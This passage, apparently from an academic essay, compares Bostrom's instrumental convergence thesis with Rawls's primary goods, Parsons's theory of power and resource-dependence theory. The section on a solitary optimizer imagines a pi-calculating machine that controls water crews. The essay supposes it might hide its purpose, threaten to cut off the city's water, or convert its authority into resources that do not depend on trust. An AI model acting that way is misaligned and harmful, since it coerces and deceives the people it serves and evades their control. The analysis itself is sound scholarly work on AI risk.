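| Bostrom's convergent means | Nearest equivalent in Rawls |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Health, a natural primary good; freedom from assault, a basic liberty |
| Goal-content integrity | Liberty of conscience, which also covers changing one's mind |
| Cognitive enhancement | Intelligence and imagination, both natural primary goods |
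| Technological perfection | None on the list |
| Resource acquisition | Income and wealth |
| None | Political liberties, offices, the social bases of self-respect |

Software may be able to secure its own existence, goals and intelligence with enough computing power, so Rawls's distinction between natural and social goods would be hard to apply to it. The goods that appear only on Rawls's list, such as the rights to vote and hold office, all depend on other people.

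The theories also differ in the range of ends they cover, though Rawls's thin theory of the good allows even very unusual ones. Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and who supports himself by solving mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says that if this is the rational plan for the man, then counting grass is his good. The man resembles Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand, and he uses money and intelligence as means. Rawls would find such a man surprising, because he thinks that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. He calls this the Aristotelian Principle, an empirical claim that narrows the range of plans his theory has to deal with.

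Justice further limits the scope of Rawls's account. A plan that requires other people's servitude has no claim to support, however rational it may be for the person who holds it. Rawls also rejects the idea that moral principles must hold in all possible worlds. He calls that "the ethics of creation", a study of how an omnipotent deity might choose among worlds, and thinks it is beyond human understanding. Bostrom's thesis about possible minds does not have these limits.

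#### Self-respect

Rawls includes self-respect because people who doubt that their plans are worth carrying out, or that they can carry them out, may lack the will to try, even if they have money, liberty and talent. Bostrom's account has no counterpart to self-respect because his argument concerns agents that do act on their goals. This may reflect a difference between people and idealized agents more than one between people and machines, since the perfectly rational consumer in an economics textbook doesn't need self-respect either.

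#### Keeping one's goals and revising them

The two theories treat final ends in nearly opposite ways. Bostrom's agent judges any change of goals by the goals it has now. The parties in the original position can't reason this way, since they don't know what their present goals are. Rawls adds that free persons don't see themselves as inevitably tied to the ends they have at any given time. They want to be able to pursue those ends, but give first priority to preserving their liberty to revise them.

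Rawls's citizens and Bostrom's agent both have reason to object if someone else rewrites their ends by force or manipulation, but they differ over changes they make themselves. A devout woman may think that losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her and, like Bostrom's agent, want to make it impossible. Under Rawls's principles, she may join a strict order, but the state may not keep her there if she later wants to leave.

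Rawls discusses a similar attitude. His principle of inclusiveness favours long-term plans that develop wider interests, and he imagines someone objecting that he misses nothing by failing to satisfy desires he can make sure he never has. Rawls answers first that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves. Someone who has achieved three aims out of four, and then takes up and achieves a fifth, moves from 75 to 80 per cent. His second answer is the Aristotelian Principle, that people enjoy using more of their abilities, as wider plans require. Neither answer should apply to Bostrom's machine, because its goal is to calculate digits of pi rather than to achieve a high proportion of its aims, and it need not enjoy anything.

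Rawls also expects citizens to adjust their ends to their circumstances. He assumes that people in a just society, who know roughly what share of primary goods they can count on, can plan accordingly. He therefore doesn't have to promise a larger share to people with expensive tastes. In the AI argument, the goal stays fixed and the agent acquires more resources to achieve it.

#### More, and enough

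The parties look more like Bostrom's agents than ordinary citizens do. They take no interest in one another's interests and don't envy anyone, and each tries to secure the highest index of primary goods for himself. Rawls warns that the parties are theoretical figures, not descriptions of real people. The citizens who live under the principles have a sense of justice that normally leads them to respect other people's claims. In Thorstad's terms, Rawls relies on a version of Goal Realization for human beings but needs no version of Goal Pursuit, because primary goods have to be useful to people whether or not people pursue them.

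Rawls also does not think that a society should go on accumulating wealth indefinitely. He argues that how much each generation should save for the next depends on how rich the society already is. A poor society should save little because saving is hard for it, and a richer one should save more. Once just institutions are secure, the net saving that justice requires falls to zero. People may save more for other reasons, but great wealth is not necessary for a good society. Beyond some point, Rawls says, it is more likely to be a hindrance, "a meaningless distraction at best if not a temptation to indulgence and emptiness".

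Rawls's remark about great wealth is in slight tension with the assumption that the parties prefer more primary goods to fewer. Strictly, the two are consistent, because the assumption is about individual shares and the remark is about what a just society needs. But an individual who turns down a higher income still can't avoid living in a rich society. If great wealth tends to distract and tempt people, then Schwartz's socialist had a point, which Rawls's own remark partly supports.

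Rawls's aim can be completed, but that alone doesn't explain the contrast with Bostrom. The aim of making 32 paperclips can also be completed, yet Bostrom's agent keeps checking its work as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values more. People do give something up when they save, since the members of each generation go without whatever it puts aside. Rawls also thinks that wealth can change what people care about, and so may leave them worse off. A machine that succeeded in keeping its goals fixed would be immune to that kind of temptation, so it would have one fewer reason to stop.

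## Parsons's theory of power as a generalized medium

Rawls counts the authority of public office among his primary goods, and nothing on Bostrom's list corresponds to it. Talcott Parsons built a theory of power around this kind of authority. He opens *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963) by criticizing a view he traces to Hobbes, that power is a general capacity to attain one's ends in dealings with other people, whatever the means. Parsons thought this was too diffuse. Money, charm, public office and a gun all help people get what they want, so this definition counts them all as power without distinguishing between them. The theorems about instrumental convergence use a definition close to the one Parsons rejected, since they measure an agent's power by how well it could do at many different goals.

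A baker might open her shop on a Sunday because a customer paid her extra, because the council ordered bakers to open during an emergency, because a friend convinced her that it would be good for business, or because a friend reminded her that she had promised to feed the neighbours. In each case somebody had the power, in Hobbes's sense, to get the shop open, so knowing that somebody had this power doesn't explain why she opened it.

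Parsons separates these cases by whether someone acts on the baker's situation or on her intentions, and whether they offer something good or hold out something bad. The customer improves her situation, and the council threatens to make it worse. The friend either gives her reasons to want to open or makes her feel that she would be wrong not to. Parsons thinks a developed society has a symbolic medium for each method. Money is the medium for offers, and power is the medium for commands backed by penalties. Influence lets people persuade others who trust their word without checking it, and value commitments let them appeal to moral obligations others have already accepted.

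Whether this definition is an improvement depends on its purpose. A sociologist explaining why people cooperate needs to distinguish a bribe from a court order. Someone worried about what a machine could bring about wants to count every means it has, so excluding force would not help.

### The definition

Parsons defines power as a "generalized capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations", and then adds several conditions. The word "obligations" already narrows the definition. A tax inspector and a robber may both demand £500 from the same man, but only the inspector's demand gives him an obligation to pay.

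The capacity must also be generalized, so it can't depend on one particular threat. A blackmailer with a compromising photograph can coerce one person, and can no longer do so after publishing it. A court, by contrast, can give orders to thousands of people about debts, fences and the custody of children, and can continue to give orders after those are carried out.

The people or organizations with the obligations must belong to some collective organization, such as a state, a company or a university. The obligations must be legitimate because of their bearing on the organization's collective goals. The man may resent his tax bill and still accept that the state needs taxes to carry out what the community has decided. Finally, there must be a presumption that anyone who refuses will suffer a penalty. Parsons adds that it doesn't matter who imposes the penalty, so a judge has power even though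 bailiffs do the collecting.

It follows that someone who gets his way only by threatening superior force is not exercising power. Parsons knew that most political theorists would disagree. Robert Dahl, for example, had written that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, a definition that covers robbery. Parsons kept his own definition because he wanted to work out its consequences.

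Parsons also distinguishes power from authority, which is the set of rules about who may use power, over whom and for what. Authority is to power roughly what property law is to money. A tax inspector can't demand payment after she retires, even though she is as clever and strong as before.

### Money and power

A banknote has no direct use, but people accept it because they expect others to accept it from them. Parsons says they gain four kinds of freedom in return. They can spend the money on anything for sale, choose between sellers, wait for a better time to buy, and accept or refuse the terms offered. A farmer who wants to barter eggs for shoes, by contrast, has to find a cobbler who wants eggs that day.

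This is a good account of what makes a means general-purpose, and some of it applies even without a market. An agent with a full battery can choose what to use the energy for and when, though it has no sellers to choose between and no terms to refuse.

Power also has no direct use. A minister's signed order doesn't itself repair a bridge, and it has an effect only if engineers and accountants treat it as binding. Parsons thinks power circulates too. He counts votes as a form of power because an election's result binds everyone, including those who voted for the losing side. Voters pass power to elected leaders, who pass some of it to officials as authority to act. The officials commit people and resources, and the public gets policies in return.

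Andrej Skerlep compares the role of force in power to the role of gold in a currency in *Krmilni mediji in posplošene forme komuniciranja*, a study of how the philosopher Jürgen Habermas reworked Parsons's theory. Gold once assured people that paper money was worth having, but they rarely used it in ordinary transactions, and there was never nearly enough of it to cover them all. Similarly, penalties, with force as the last resort, assure people that the authorities mean what they say, but no police force could make an entire population pay its taxes if everybody refused at once. A government that has to use force for every order is like a trader who barters with lumps of gold instead of using money.

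The political scientist David Baldwin attacked Parsons's comparison of power to money in *Money and Power* (1971). Most theorists, he says, had come to see power as a relation between people, distinct from the resources that help create it. Parsons instead treats power as something people possess and use. Baldwin thinks political power corresponds to purchasing power, which is a relation between a buyer and a seller, and that money is only one resource for creating that relation. An honest face or a good reputation can sometimes work almost as well. Money can also fail, as when someone tries to use an American quarter in a French vending machine.

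This objection is partly about words, because Parsons could call the relation something else and keep his theory of the medium. Baldwin's remarks about barter are more substantive. Economists distinguish barter from monetary exchange by asking whether people accept a thing to use it or to trade it later. Parsons and his collaborator Karl Deutsch distinguish political barter mainly by how specific the exchange is. If voters support a government in return for a new school, that is barter, but if they give it general loyalty in return for general leadership, they are using a political currency. By the economists' test, the voters may still be bartering, because they have swapped one very broad thing for another and can't trade the leadership they received for something else.

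The comparison between power and money works better inside organizations. A minister can hand authority to an agency, which can hand some of it to a regional office, and the office can use it on people the minister has never met. Even there, unlike money, authority usually comes with rules about what it is for.

### How power can grow

Many writers have assumed that one person can gain power only if others lose the same amount. James Read traces this assumption in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (2012), from ancient Java and Thucydides to present-day theorists of international relations. Hobbes wrote in *Elements of Law* that equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other, so that a man's power is only his excess over his rival's. But Read points out that Hobbes's definition of power in *Leviathan* does not imply this. If power is a person's means to some future good, two people can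 both have more of it.

Parsons accepted that power is a fixed sum in some settings. If two candidates want the same office, one of them must lose. He denied that power is a fixed sum in a whole society, and used banking to explain why.

On the simple textbook account, suppose people deposit £1,000 in a bank that keeps a tenth of its deposits in reserve and lends the rest. The depositors can still withdraw their £1,000, and a borrower now has £900 to spend as well. The people he pays may deposit that £900, and the bank can then lend £810 of it. If this continues, total deposits approach £10,000, the original sum divided by the reserve ratio. Nobody has had to give up £9,000 to make this possible. The borrowers owe the bank money, but before they repay it they can build workshops and hire people, and if they use the loans well, the economy produces more.

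Parsons compares elected leaders to bankers. Voters deposit power with them and can take it back only at the next election, a restriction he compares to banking hours. If the leaders did only what their supporters specifically asked for, they would give out as much power as they took in. But winning an election usually gives them more freedom than that.

Suppose a party wins an election after promising to repair roads and shorten hospital waiting lists. Once in office, it also starts building a national water system that will take fifteen years and that hardly any voter asked for. The government imposes new binding obligations on ministries and contractors, and it authorizes local councils to buy land and hire engineers. The voters still have their votes, and the councils can now do things nobody could do before. If the water system works, people have more reason to trust the next large project.

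According to Parsons, a government cannot create new power with its existing authority alone. Its leaders must also use influence, including the prestige of their office, to persuade people that the new commitments are worth making. A bank relies on power to create another medium, money, because the law makes the bank's loan contracts binding.

Even a sound bank couldn't repay all its depositors on the same day, and a government that has created power in this way faces a similar risk. Suppose the water system runs late and every group that supported the government demands what it was promised at once. The government can't satisfy them all, so it has to set rigid priorities and abandon some of its commitments. People who see this become less willing to wait. Officials start to insist on their formal authority and have to back up orders that people used to follow on trust. Parsons calls this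 process power deflation. In the extreme case, only force still works, just as people in a banking panic may accept only gold.

Power inflation begins when an authority makes more commitments than can be fulfilled. A ministry might send head teachers ten new directives a week, each marked as the top priority, when the schools have the staff to carry out only two. The head teachers learn to ignore most of them, so each directive has less effect than before, even though the ministry has the same legal authority.

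The banking comparison has a gap. We can use a bank's reserve ratio to calculate how much money its loans could create, but nobody can calculate how much power a government could create from a given amount of support. Parsons can therefore explain why confidence matters, but not how much a government can safely promise.

His conclusion that power is not a fixed sum doesn't depend on filling the gap. Read offers a better argument for it, based on democratic competition. A party that loses an election will accept the result only if the rules protect its ability to act in future and perhaps win next time. Creating and maintaining such rules takes power, and the rules let both parties do more than they could in a civil war. Read still calls Parsons's theory "insightful but flawed", and thinks any convincing theory of this kind must explain conflict and inequality as well as cooperation.

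### Whose collective goals?

The best-known criticism of Parsons's theory is that it leaves out conflict. Anthony Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, says that Parsons mainly wanted to correct what he saw as major flaws in the traditional view of power as coercion, but finds Parsons's alternative at least as partisan. Giddens thinks Parsons either dismisses the main points at issue as unimportant or ignores them. If power is legitimate by definition, it is easy to forget that some people exercise it over others, whose interests may differ.

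Parsons could fairly reply that he never denied the existence of coercion and only gave it another name. But in a mining town where the company owns the houses, the newspaper and the school, everyone might agree that high output from the mine is their common goal. The company's orders are generalized and binding, people regard them as legitimate because of that goal, and anyone who disobeys can expect to lose his house. The company has power on Parsons's definition, whether the townspeople formed their views independently or agree with the company because it controls what they read and learn.

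Giddens argues that the real issues between Parsons and Ralf Dahrendorf, a leading theorist of coercion, were how a society comes to have shared values and what maintains people's agreement on them. In his view, both were wrong to suggest that they mainly disagreed about whether shared values hold a society together. Steven Lukes later went further and argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that conflict never arises. Parsons's definition of power doesn't rule this out, but his theory treats legitimacy as something the culture supplies, so it gives us little reason to look for power used in this way.

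The French sociologist François Chazel had already objected that Parsons got the order wrong. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964), he describes power as a concrete capacity that rests on control of force and exists before anyone recognizes it as lawful. In the Norman conquest of England, for example, William defeated the English army before he became king, and many of his new subjects came to accept his rule only because they could not remove him.

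Parsons could agree with all of that and say that William at first had only the means of coercion, and acquired power as people came to treat his commands as binding. The distinction is real, because a king whose sheriffs can collect taxes by letter needs far fewer soldiers than an invader who has to seize the grain himself. But Chazel is right that the soldiers came first, and Parsons's theory explains how recognized power works much better than it explains how anyone gets into a position to be recognized.

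Chazel also argues that power sets up a relation between a superior and a subordinate, so it isn't an instrument in the way that money is. An officer who gives an order is acting as a superior, but buying a loaf doesn't make a customer the baker's superior. Parsons knew that authority comes in ranks, but his comparison with money makes this look like a minor difference between power and money.

Habermas's criticism begins from the same inequality. As Skerlep explains, a seller is in principle free to refuse a bad offer, and a sale normally benefits both sides. A subordinate who refuses an order faces a penalty, so he starts at a disadvantage. An appeal to collective goals is supposed to make up for this, because he will share in what the organization achieves, but it does so only if the goals really are collective. The person giving the orders often has the most say over what the goals are.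 For Habermas, the people who must obey therefore have to be able to ask for reasons and reject bad ones.

Money doesn't need legitimation of this kind. A shopkeeper doesn't ask whether a customer deserves her income before taking her ten-pound note. People sometimes question the whole economic system, but they then treat it as a political question about the legitimacy of the social order. Parsons also held that power must be legitimate, and said that a society's values supply this legitimacy, much as a factor of production is supplied to an economy. Habermas thinks that no set of values can permanently settle whether power is legitimate, because people can always ask for new reasons.

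He adds some practical differences between power and money. Uniforms, seals and official signatures show that someone has power, but they don't measure it as prices measure economic value. An organization chart ranks people's formal authority, but much of the power in an organization is informal. An elected politician's mandate resembles a bank deposit, though it tends to shrink because using power often provokes opposition. Power also tends to stay attached to particular people and settings, so it can't circulate as freely as money does. A popular mayor, for example, may be able to get things done that her successor in the same office can't.

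Habermas still kept much of the theory, accepting money and power as the media that coordinate a modern economy and its administration. He thought influence and value commitments were different because they depend on people understanding and believing one another, a process that a symbol can shorten but not replace. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last section of his *Theory of Communicative Action*, he argues that money and power do harm when they replace language in areas such as raising children and passing on a culture.

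These criticisms show that power in Parsons's sense is much less like cash than he supposed, because people can ask what it is for. His comparison is still useful, since organizations depend on people following orders without resistance, and that willingness can grow or collapse in ways that resemble credit.

### A solitary optimizer

Baldwin remarks that Robinson Crusoe could have neither political power nor purchasing power until Friday arrived. Crusoe could pick apples, but he had no one to buy them from. The same is true of a machine that is alone in its environment and tries to achieve its goal as well as possible. It could have energy, computers, tools and a long future in which to use them, and all of these are power in Hobbes's sense. It could also have gold and weapons, but it couldn't use the gold as money or the weapons to back up commands.

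Making copies of itself would not obviously change this. If a thousand copies all had the goal of calculating pi and trusted one another, they would need to share information and divide up the work, but none would need a penalty to make it do its part. Parsons's media solve a problem among people and organizations that have their own purposes. The copies would need something like power only if their goals diverged, or if each cared more about its own share of the digits than about the total.

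A machine that works among people could have power in Parsons's full sense. Suppose a city's water company authorizes a machine to close valves and send out repair crews, and the crews treat its instructions as binding. The machine can now use their labour for thousands of jobs, many of which the company didn't foresee. But suppose its only final goal is to calculate pi. If it told the crews to build a computing centre, they would ask what this had to do with water, and they would have no obligation to obey. The machine would have to hide the purpose of the work or justify it somehow. Authority is useful for many tasks that serve an organization's goals, but it doesn't follow that it is useful for almost any final end.

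The machine might instead threaten to cut off the city's water unless people built the computers. Parsons would not call this power, because it rested only on the threat, but the computers would be just as useful for calculating pi. The Hobbesian definition is better for predicting what such a machine might do, because the machine has no reason to care whether its means are legitimate unless that affects how well they work.

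Legitimacy often affects how easily a machine could get people to do what it wants. A machine that relied on threats would have to keep watching people and be able to punish them, while one with recognized authority could get the same work done by sending a message. But authority is lost when people stop recognizing it, whereas a charged battery keeps its energy whatever anyone thinks of its owner. A machine that depended on recognized authority would therefore have a reason to keep people's trust. If it expected to lose that trust, it would also have a reason to use its remaining authority to acquire things that don't depend on trust, much as a nervous depositor withdraws his savings and buys gold.

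## Resource-dependence theory

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that saying somebody has power is empty unless we add over whom. A foreman, for example, may dominate his crew but fear his landlord. Emerson therefore treated power as a relation between two parties, as Baldwin later did in criticizing Parsons. Emerson thought that generalized power, taken literally, was probably meaningless, though he allowed that a person's power might extend across a limited set of relations. A court's authority over the people in its district, which Parsons would call generalized, could be power of this limited kind.

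### Power as the other party's need

Emerson's parties can be persons or groups. A depends on B if B can help or hinder something that A wants. A's dependence rises with how much A cares about the goals that B can help with. It falls with how easily A could achieve them elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. Emerson then equates one party's power with the other's dependence:

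- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

He reports two experiments that fit this account. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups accepted them. He gives no formula for combining the two factors because he considers that an empirical question. The sociologist James Coleman later developed a mathematical theory of control over resources. In business, one simple measure of dependence is what a party would lose if the relation ended.

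Suppose a mill sells flour to two bakers, Ana and Ben, who each earn £1,000 a week. Ana could buy from another mill and still earn £900. Ben's bread needs a flour that only this mill grinds, and without it he would earn nothing. The mill makes a weekly profit of £500 from each baker. If it lost one, it could sell the spare flour in the next town for a profit of £400.

| Relation | Baker's dependence on the mill | Mill's dependence on the baker | Mill's power advantage |
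|---|---|---|---|
| Mill and Ana | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| Mill and Ben | £1,000 | £100 | £900 |

The mill could raise Ben's bill by almost £1,000 a week before he would be better off closing, but Ana would leave once her bill had risen by £100. The mill has the same machinery and money in the bank in both relations, so we can't determine its power from a list of what it owns.

Two parties that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. If two firms would each lose £1 million by parting, either can get the other to put up with a great deal. Emerson calls the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation. Cohesion is £100 for the mill and Ana, and £550 for the mill and Ben.

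Emerson thinks unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then has reason to change the relation. His definition of dependence allows four ways of restoring the balance:

- Ben can withdraw, by coming to care less about baking.
- He can find an alternative. If another mill learned to grind his flour and he could earn £800 with it, his dependence would fall to £200.
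- He can give the miller status, for example by printing the miller's name on every loaf, until the miller would hate to lose him.
- He can form a coalition with Ana, so that they buy together or not at all. If the next town needs only enough flour for one baker, losing both would cost the mill £600 a week.

Withdrawal and status both work by changing what somebody wants. A machine with Bostrom's goal-content integrity would not withdraw from its final goal because someone else controlled the means to it. It would have more reason to look for other suppliers or allies, or to make itself valuable to whoever held the means. People are more flexible, and Emerson notes that the weaker party in a relation often changes its values so that giving in hurts less, as when children adopt their parents' rules as their own. This does not change the balance of power.

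Emerson also uses coalitions to explain authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish his car, the others would side with the lecturer. Parsons made legitimacy part of the definition of power, while Emerson explains legitimacy by asking who would support whom. This partly answers Chazel's question about how anyone comes to have recognized power.

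### From persons to organizations

Resource-dependence theory took its main form in *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), which applied Emerson's idea to firms, universities and other organizations. An organization must acquire and keep resources to survive, and other organizations control many of them. In Pfeffer and Salancik's view, this dependence makes outside control of an organization "possible and almost inevitable". The resources include money, materials, information and legitimacy. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) points out that Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy matters mainly when whoever confers it also controls information or material resources.

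A resource is critical if the organization could not keep working without it, even if it is a tiny part of the budget. Ben may spend only £10 a week on yeast, but he can't make his bread without it. If ten shops stock yeast, though, he depends little on any one of them. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that uncertainty forces an organization to act only when it concerns a critical resource on which the organization depends.

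Organizations also face conflicting demands. A hospital's insurers may want shorter stays while its doctors want more time with each patient, and the hospital needs both groups. Satisfying one group limits what it can do for the others. Giving in can encourage further demands, because other groups see that pressure works. Wry and colleagues write that this picture of an environment made up of organizations with different purposes is probably the theory's most distinctive insight, and that researchers have largely neglected it.

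Most of Pfeffer and Salancik's book is about how organizations can manage dependence. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, arrange many of the options by how much they constrain the organization that uses them. A firm can keep several suppliers, or grow so large that others can't ignore it. It can join a trade association. It can form an alliance or a joint venture with the firm it depends on, which secures access to what it needs but commits it to a partner. It can also offer that firm a seat on its board, which gives an outsider an interest in its survival but also some say in its management.

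A merger constrains the firm most. Buying a supplier or a major customer brings the dependence inside the firm. Buying a competitor removes a rival and strengthens the firm's position with everyone else. Buying a business in an unrelated field reduces the firm's reliance on any one partner.

Firms can also try to change the law. Davis and Cobb describe a large real-estate company in Michigan that faced an unwanted takeover bid and persuaded the state legislature to block it. The stated reason was to save local jobs, but blocking the bid also saved the jobs of the company's own managers.

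Outside pressure also affects who runs an organization. If new laws create serious problems for a firm, its lawyers are likely to gain influence because they are best able to handle the problems, and the firm may then choose a lawyer as its next chief executive. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that dismissing an executive is often partly symbolic. They believed circumstances explain much more of an organization's performance than its leaders do, but a dismissal can reassure investors that somebody is acting.

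### How close this comes to instrumental convergence

In a passage that Scott and Davis quote, Pfeffer and Salancik write that "growth enhances the organization's survival value". Large organizations have more leverage, can resist pressure longer and have more time to notice threats. A museum and a steelworks have very different purposes, but both have reason to secure their funds and supplies. Bostrom makes a very similar point about survival and resources.

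Bostrom, however, explains the pursuit of resources by reasoning from an agent's goal, whereas an organization might come to pursue them without anyone reasoning this way. Organizations that fail to attract support tend to close, so most of those we observe are fairly good at attracting it, whatever their founders wanted. Banks, customers and regulators also put pressure on the people who run an organization while it survives.

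Managers also have interests of their own. According to Davis and Cobb, the theory assumes that managers want the organization to survive and want more autonomy for themselves, and power often matters more to them than profit. Suppose a charity is founded to eradicate a disease and succeeds. On Bostrom's argument, the charity has no reason to continue because its goal is complete, but its staff may still want to keep their jobs. If they find a new disease to fight, the charity's survival is poor evidence about what having a goal, by itself, gives an agent reason to do.

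Sheppard (1995), as Nienhüser reports, compared companies that survived with companies that did not. Companies were more likely to survive if they controlled more resources, had more directors on other companies' boards and worked in stable industries. This supports something like Goal Realization, with survival as the goal, but it doesn't show whether the survivors had gathered those resources in order to survive.

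Reducing dependence is also a different aim from accumulating resources, and Bostrom's list has no separate entry for it. Suppose a supermarket offers Ben a contract that would double his income but make up 80 per cent of his sales. He should accept if he wants resources, but he may refuse if he wants to avoid dependence, because the supermarket could soon dictate his prices and recipes. Young technology companies face this choice when established corporations offer to invest in them, since an investor may take their ideas. Davis and Cobb describe a 2008 study by Katila and colleagues, which found that new firms entered such relationships when they badly needed money or managerial help and had ways to protect themselves.

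The need for resources also has nearly opposite consequences in the two theories. In the AI argument, it makes a machine dangerous, while for Pfeffer and Salancik it allows outsiders to control an organization. Both can be true, depending on the alternatives available. A machine that had to buy electricity from one company, which could easily do without its business, would be in Ben's position. Like Ben, it would also have reason to find another supplier, so the company's control might not last. The theory doesn't apply to a singleton, which has no rivals of this kind, but it can apply to models with several AI agents.

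### What the tests found

Researchers cite Pfeffer and Salancik far more often than they test their theory. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles that cited their book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. They judged that 1,442 of these made no attempt to use the theory, and only 88 tested its arguments. Pfeffer complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Even so, Wry and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports its predictions well, except for mixed results on boards of directors.

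#### Mergers between industries

In a 1972 study, Pfeffer tested whether mergers between industries follow the pattern of trade between them. If firms merge to manage dependence, they should often buy firms in the industries they trade with most, and Pfeffer found that they did. Within industries, mergers were most common where the few largest firms held a moderate share of the market. In an industry with hundreds of small firms, buying one rival makes little difference. In one with three giants, the firms can watch one another easily, and competition law may block a merger. At moderate concentration, a firm has too many rivals to coordinate with, but few enough that each one matters.

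Finkelstein (1997), in *Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence*, rebuilt essentially the same data as Pfeffer and applied more precise methods. The effect of dependence was still statistically significant, but its explanatory power was "greatly diminished". It also varied over time and between industries, which suggests that the theory holds only under certain conditions. Nienhüser gives a more favourable account of the study, reporting that Finkelstein's correlations for 1948 to 1969 were nearly identical to Pfeffer's and held up when he controlled for other influences. Finkelstein's own summary is the better guide to his results.

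Even a strong correlation between trade and mergers across industries would not show why firms merge. Economists who think firms merge to save the costs of dealing with outsiders would also expect trading partners to merge. In addition, Davis and Cobb point out that a pattern among groups need not hold among their members. In the 2008 American presidential election, over 90 per cent of black voters supported Barack Obama, but the correlation across states between the black share of the population and Obama's share of the vote was slightly negative. Similarly, firms in two industries may trade heavily and merge often even though the firms that merge do not trade with each other.

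In early work on boards, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared more directors in some kinds of industry than in others. But American law had prohibited competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The apparent overlaps most likely came from misleading industry data, because the official category for chemicals included the chemical company DuPont, the drug maker Merck and the cosmetics firm Revlon. Later work found that firms rarely had board ties with their major suppliers or customers. However, a 2006 study by Westphal and colleagues found that directors tried to rebuild broken friendships with people at such suppliers and customers, so they may have been pursuing the same aim less formally.

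#### Universities and government contracts

Salancik and Pfeffer tested the theory inside an organization in their 1974 study of a university budget. According to Nienhüser's summary, departments that brought in more of the important resources also received more of the university's internal resources. This fits the idea that the university depended on these departments. But a department with a generous budget can also hire people who win more outside money, so such a correlation could partly reflect the effect of past budgets.

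Two other early studies looked at firms that sell to governments. Israeli managers were more willing to meet hypothetical government demands when their companies made a larger share of their sales to state organizations. A 1979 study by Salancik found that American firms more dependent on government contracts were more likely to meet official demands for equal treatment of women. These studies test Emerson's central claim more directly than the merger studies do because they measure compliance, although the Israeli study measured only what managers said they would do.

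#### Imbalance and mutual dependence

In 2005, Casciaro and Piskorski split Pfeffer and Salancik's concept of interdependence into power imbalance and mutual dependence. Power imbalance is the difference between two parties' levels of dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is their sum. For Ben and the mill, the difference is £900 and the sum is £1,100. If the mill and another customer would each lose £550 by parting, the sum is also £1,100, but there is no imbalance.

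Among American public companies from 1985 to 2000, mutual dependence made mergers and acquisitions between industries more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. Davis and Cobb explain that a powerful firm is reluctant to merge with a firm that depends on it, because it would lose its advantage. Ben might want to own the mill, but the miller profits from Ben's dependence. In Gulati and Sytch's (2007) terms, both kinds of dependence give a weaker firm a motive to merge, but mutual dependence makes it better able to overcome the stronger partner's resistance.

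An agent can have an excellent reason to want something and still not get it because somebody else has to agree, which matters for instrumental convergence. We can't tell from merger statistics alone whether firms like Ben's tried to merge and failed, or expected a refusal and never tried.

Power can also reduce the stronger party's profit. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that imbalance gives the stronger party a larger share of the gains from each exchange but makes exchanges less frequent, partly because the weaker party finds the terms unfair. Suppose two firms make 100 deals a year, and each deal produces a gain of £10. If the firms split the gains equally, each firm gets £500. If the stronger firm takes 70 per cent and the number of deals falls to 60, it gets only £420. They predict that the stronger party's profit falls in this way when mutual dependence is high, and they support the prediction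 with profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. So even a party that wants only money may earn more with less power over its partner.

#### Combining the tests

The broadest evidence comes from a 2013 meta-analysis, Drees and Heugens's *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, which pooled 140 published and 7 unpublished studies. It found that organizations facing resource dependence formed more alliances, joint ventures, shared boards and mergers, and brought more production in-house. These arrangements were associated with greater legitimacy and greater autonomy, meaning freedom to decide how to use one's own resources. Autonomy helped to explain why the arrangements were associated with better performance, but legitimacy did not. Some organizations may therefore form ties to gain social acceptance rather than to make money.

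This is much better evidence that dependence and these arrangements are associated than any one of the early studies provides. It is less informative about motives, because firms also form alliances to share knowledge or spread risk. It does support distinguishing independence from wealth, since greater autonomy was a separate result from better performance.

### Which response will an organization choose?

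The main criticism is that the theory attributes a motive to organizations without predicting how they will act on it. Nienhüser says that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many possible responses and illustrate them well, but offer no systematic propositions about when organizations will comply with a demand and when they will try to avoid it. Emerson had already conceded that predicting which of his four balancing operations will occur requires analysing the particular case. If a merger, an alliance, a new director and a search for other suppliers all count as confirmation, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Nienhüser still considers it well confirmed on the whole.

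Davis and Cobb suggest that managers should choose the least constraining arrangement that will let them minimize uncertainty and dependence and maximize their autonomy. This rule would explain why a firm with plenty of suppliers doesn't buy one of them. It is less helpful when the aims conflict. For example, a long contract with one supplier reduces uncertainty but increases dependence, and we can't tell from the rule whether a firm will sign it.

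Later studies make more definite predictions. Wry and colleagues report a 2004 study by Beckman and colleagues, which found that firms strengthened their existing ties when a problem affected the whole industry, and formed new and broader ties when it affected only them. Schildt, Laamanen and Keil (2010), in *Mergers and acquisitions as a response to intra-industry dependence*, found that firms with overlapping technologies were less likely to reduce their dependence by acquisition if they already had alliances, or if many other firms were working on similar technology. The work on power imbalance also predicts that a merger is less likely when the stronger party has more to lose by agreeing.

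The law also affects the choice. Drees and Heugens found that after the United States adopted guidelines on mergers between competitors, firms turned from mergers to alliances and joint ventures, and the remaining mergers became less profitable. Firms presumably had much the same motive as before, but merging had become a more expensive way to act on it.

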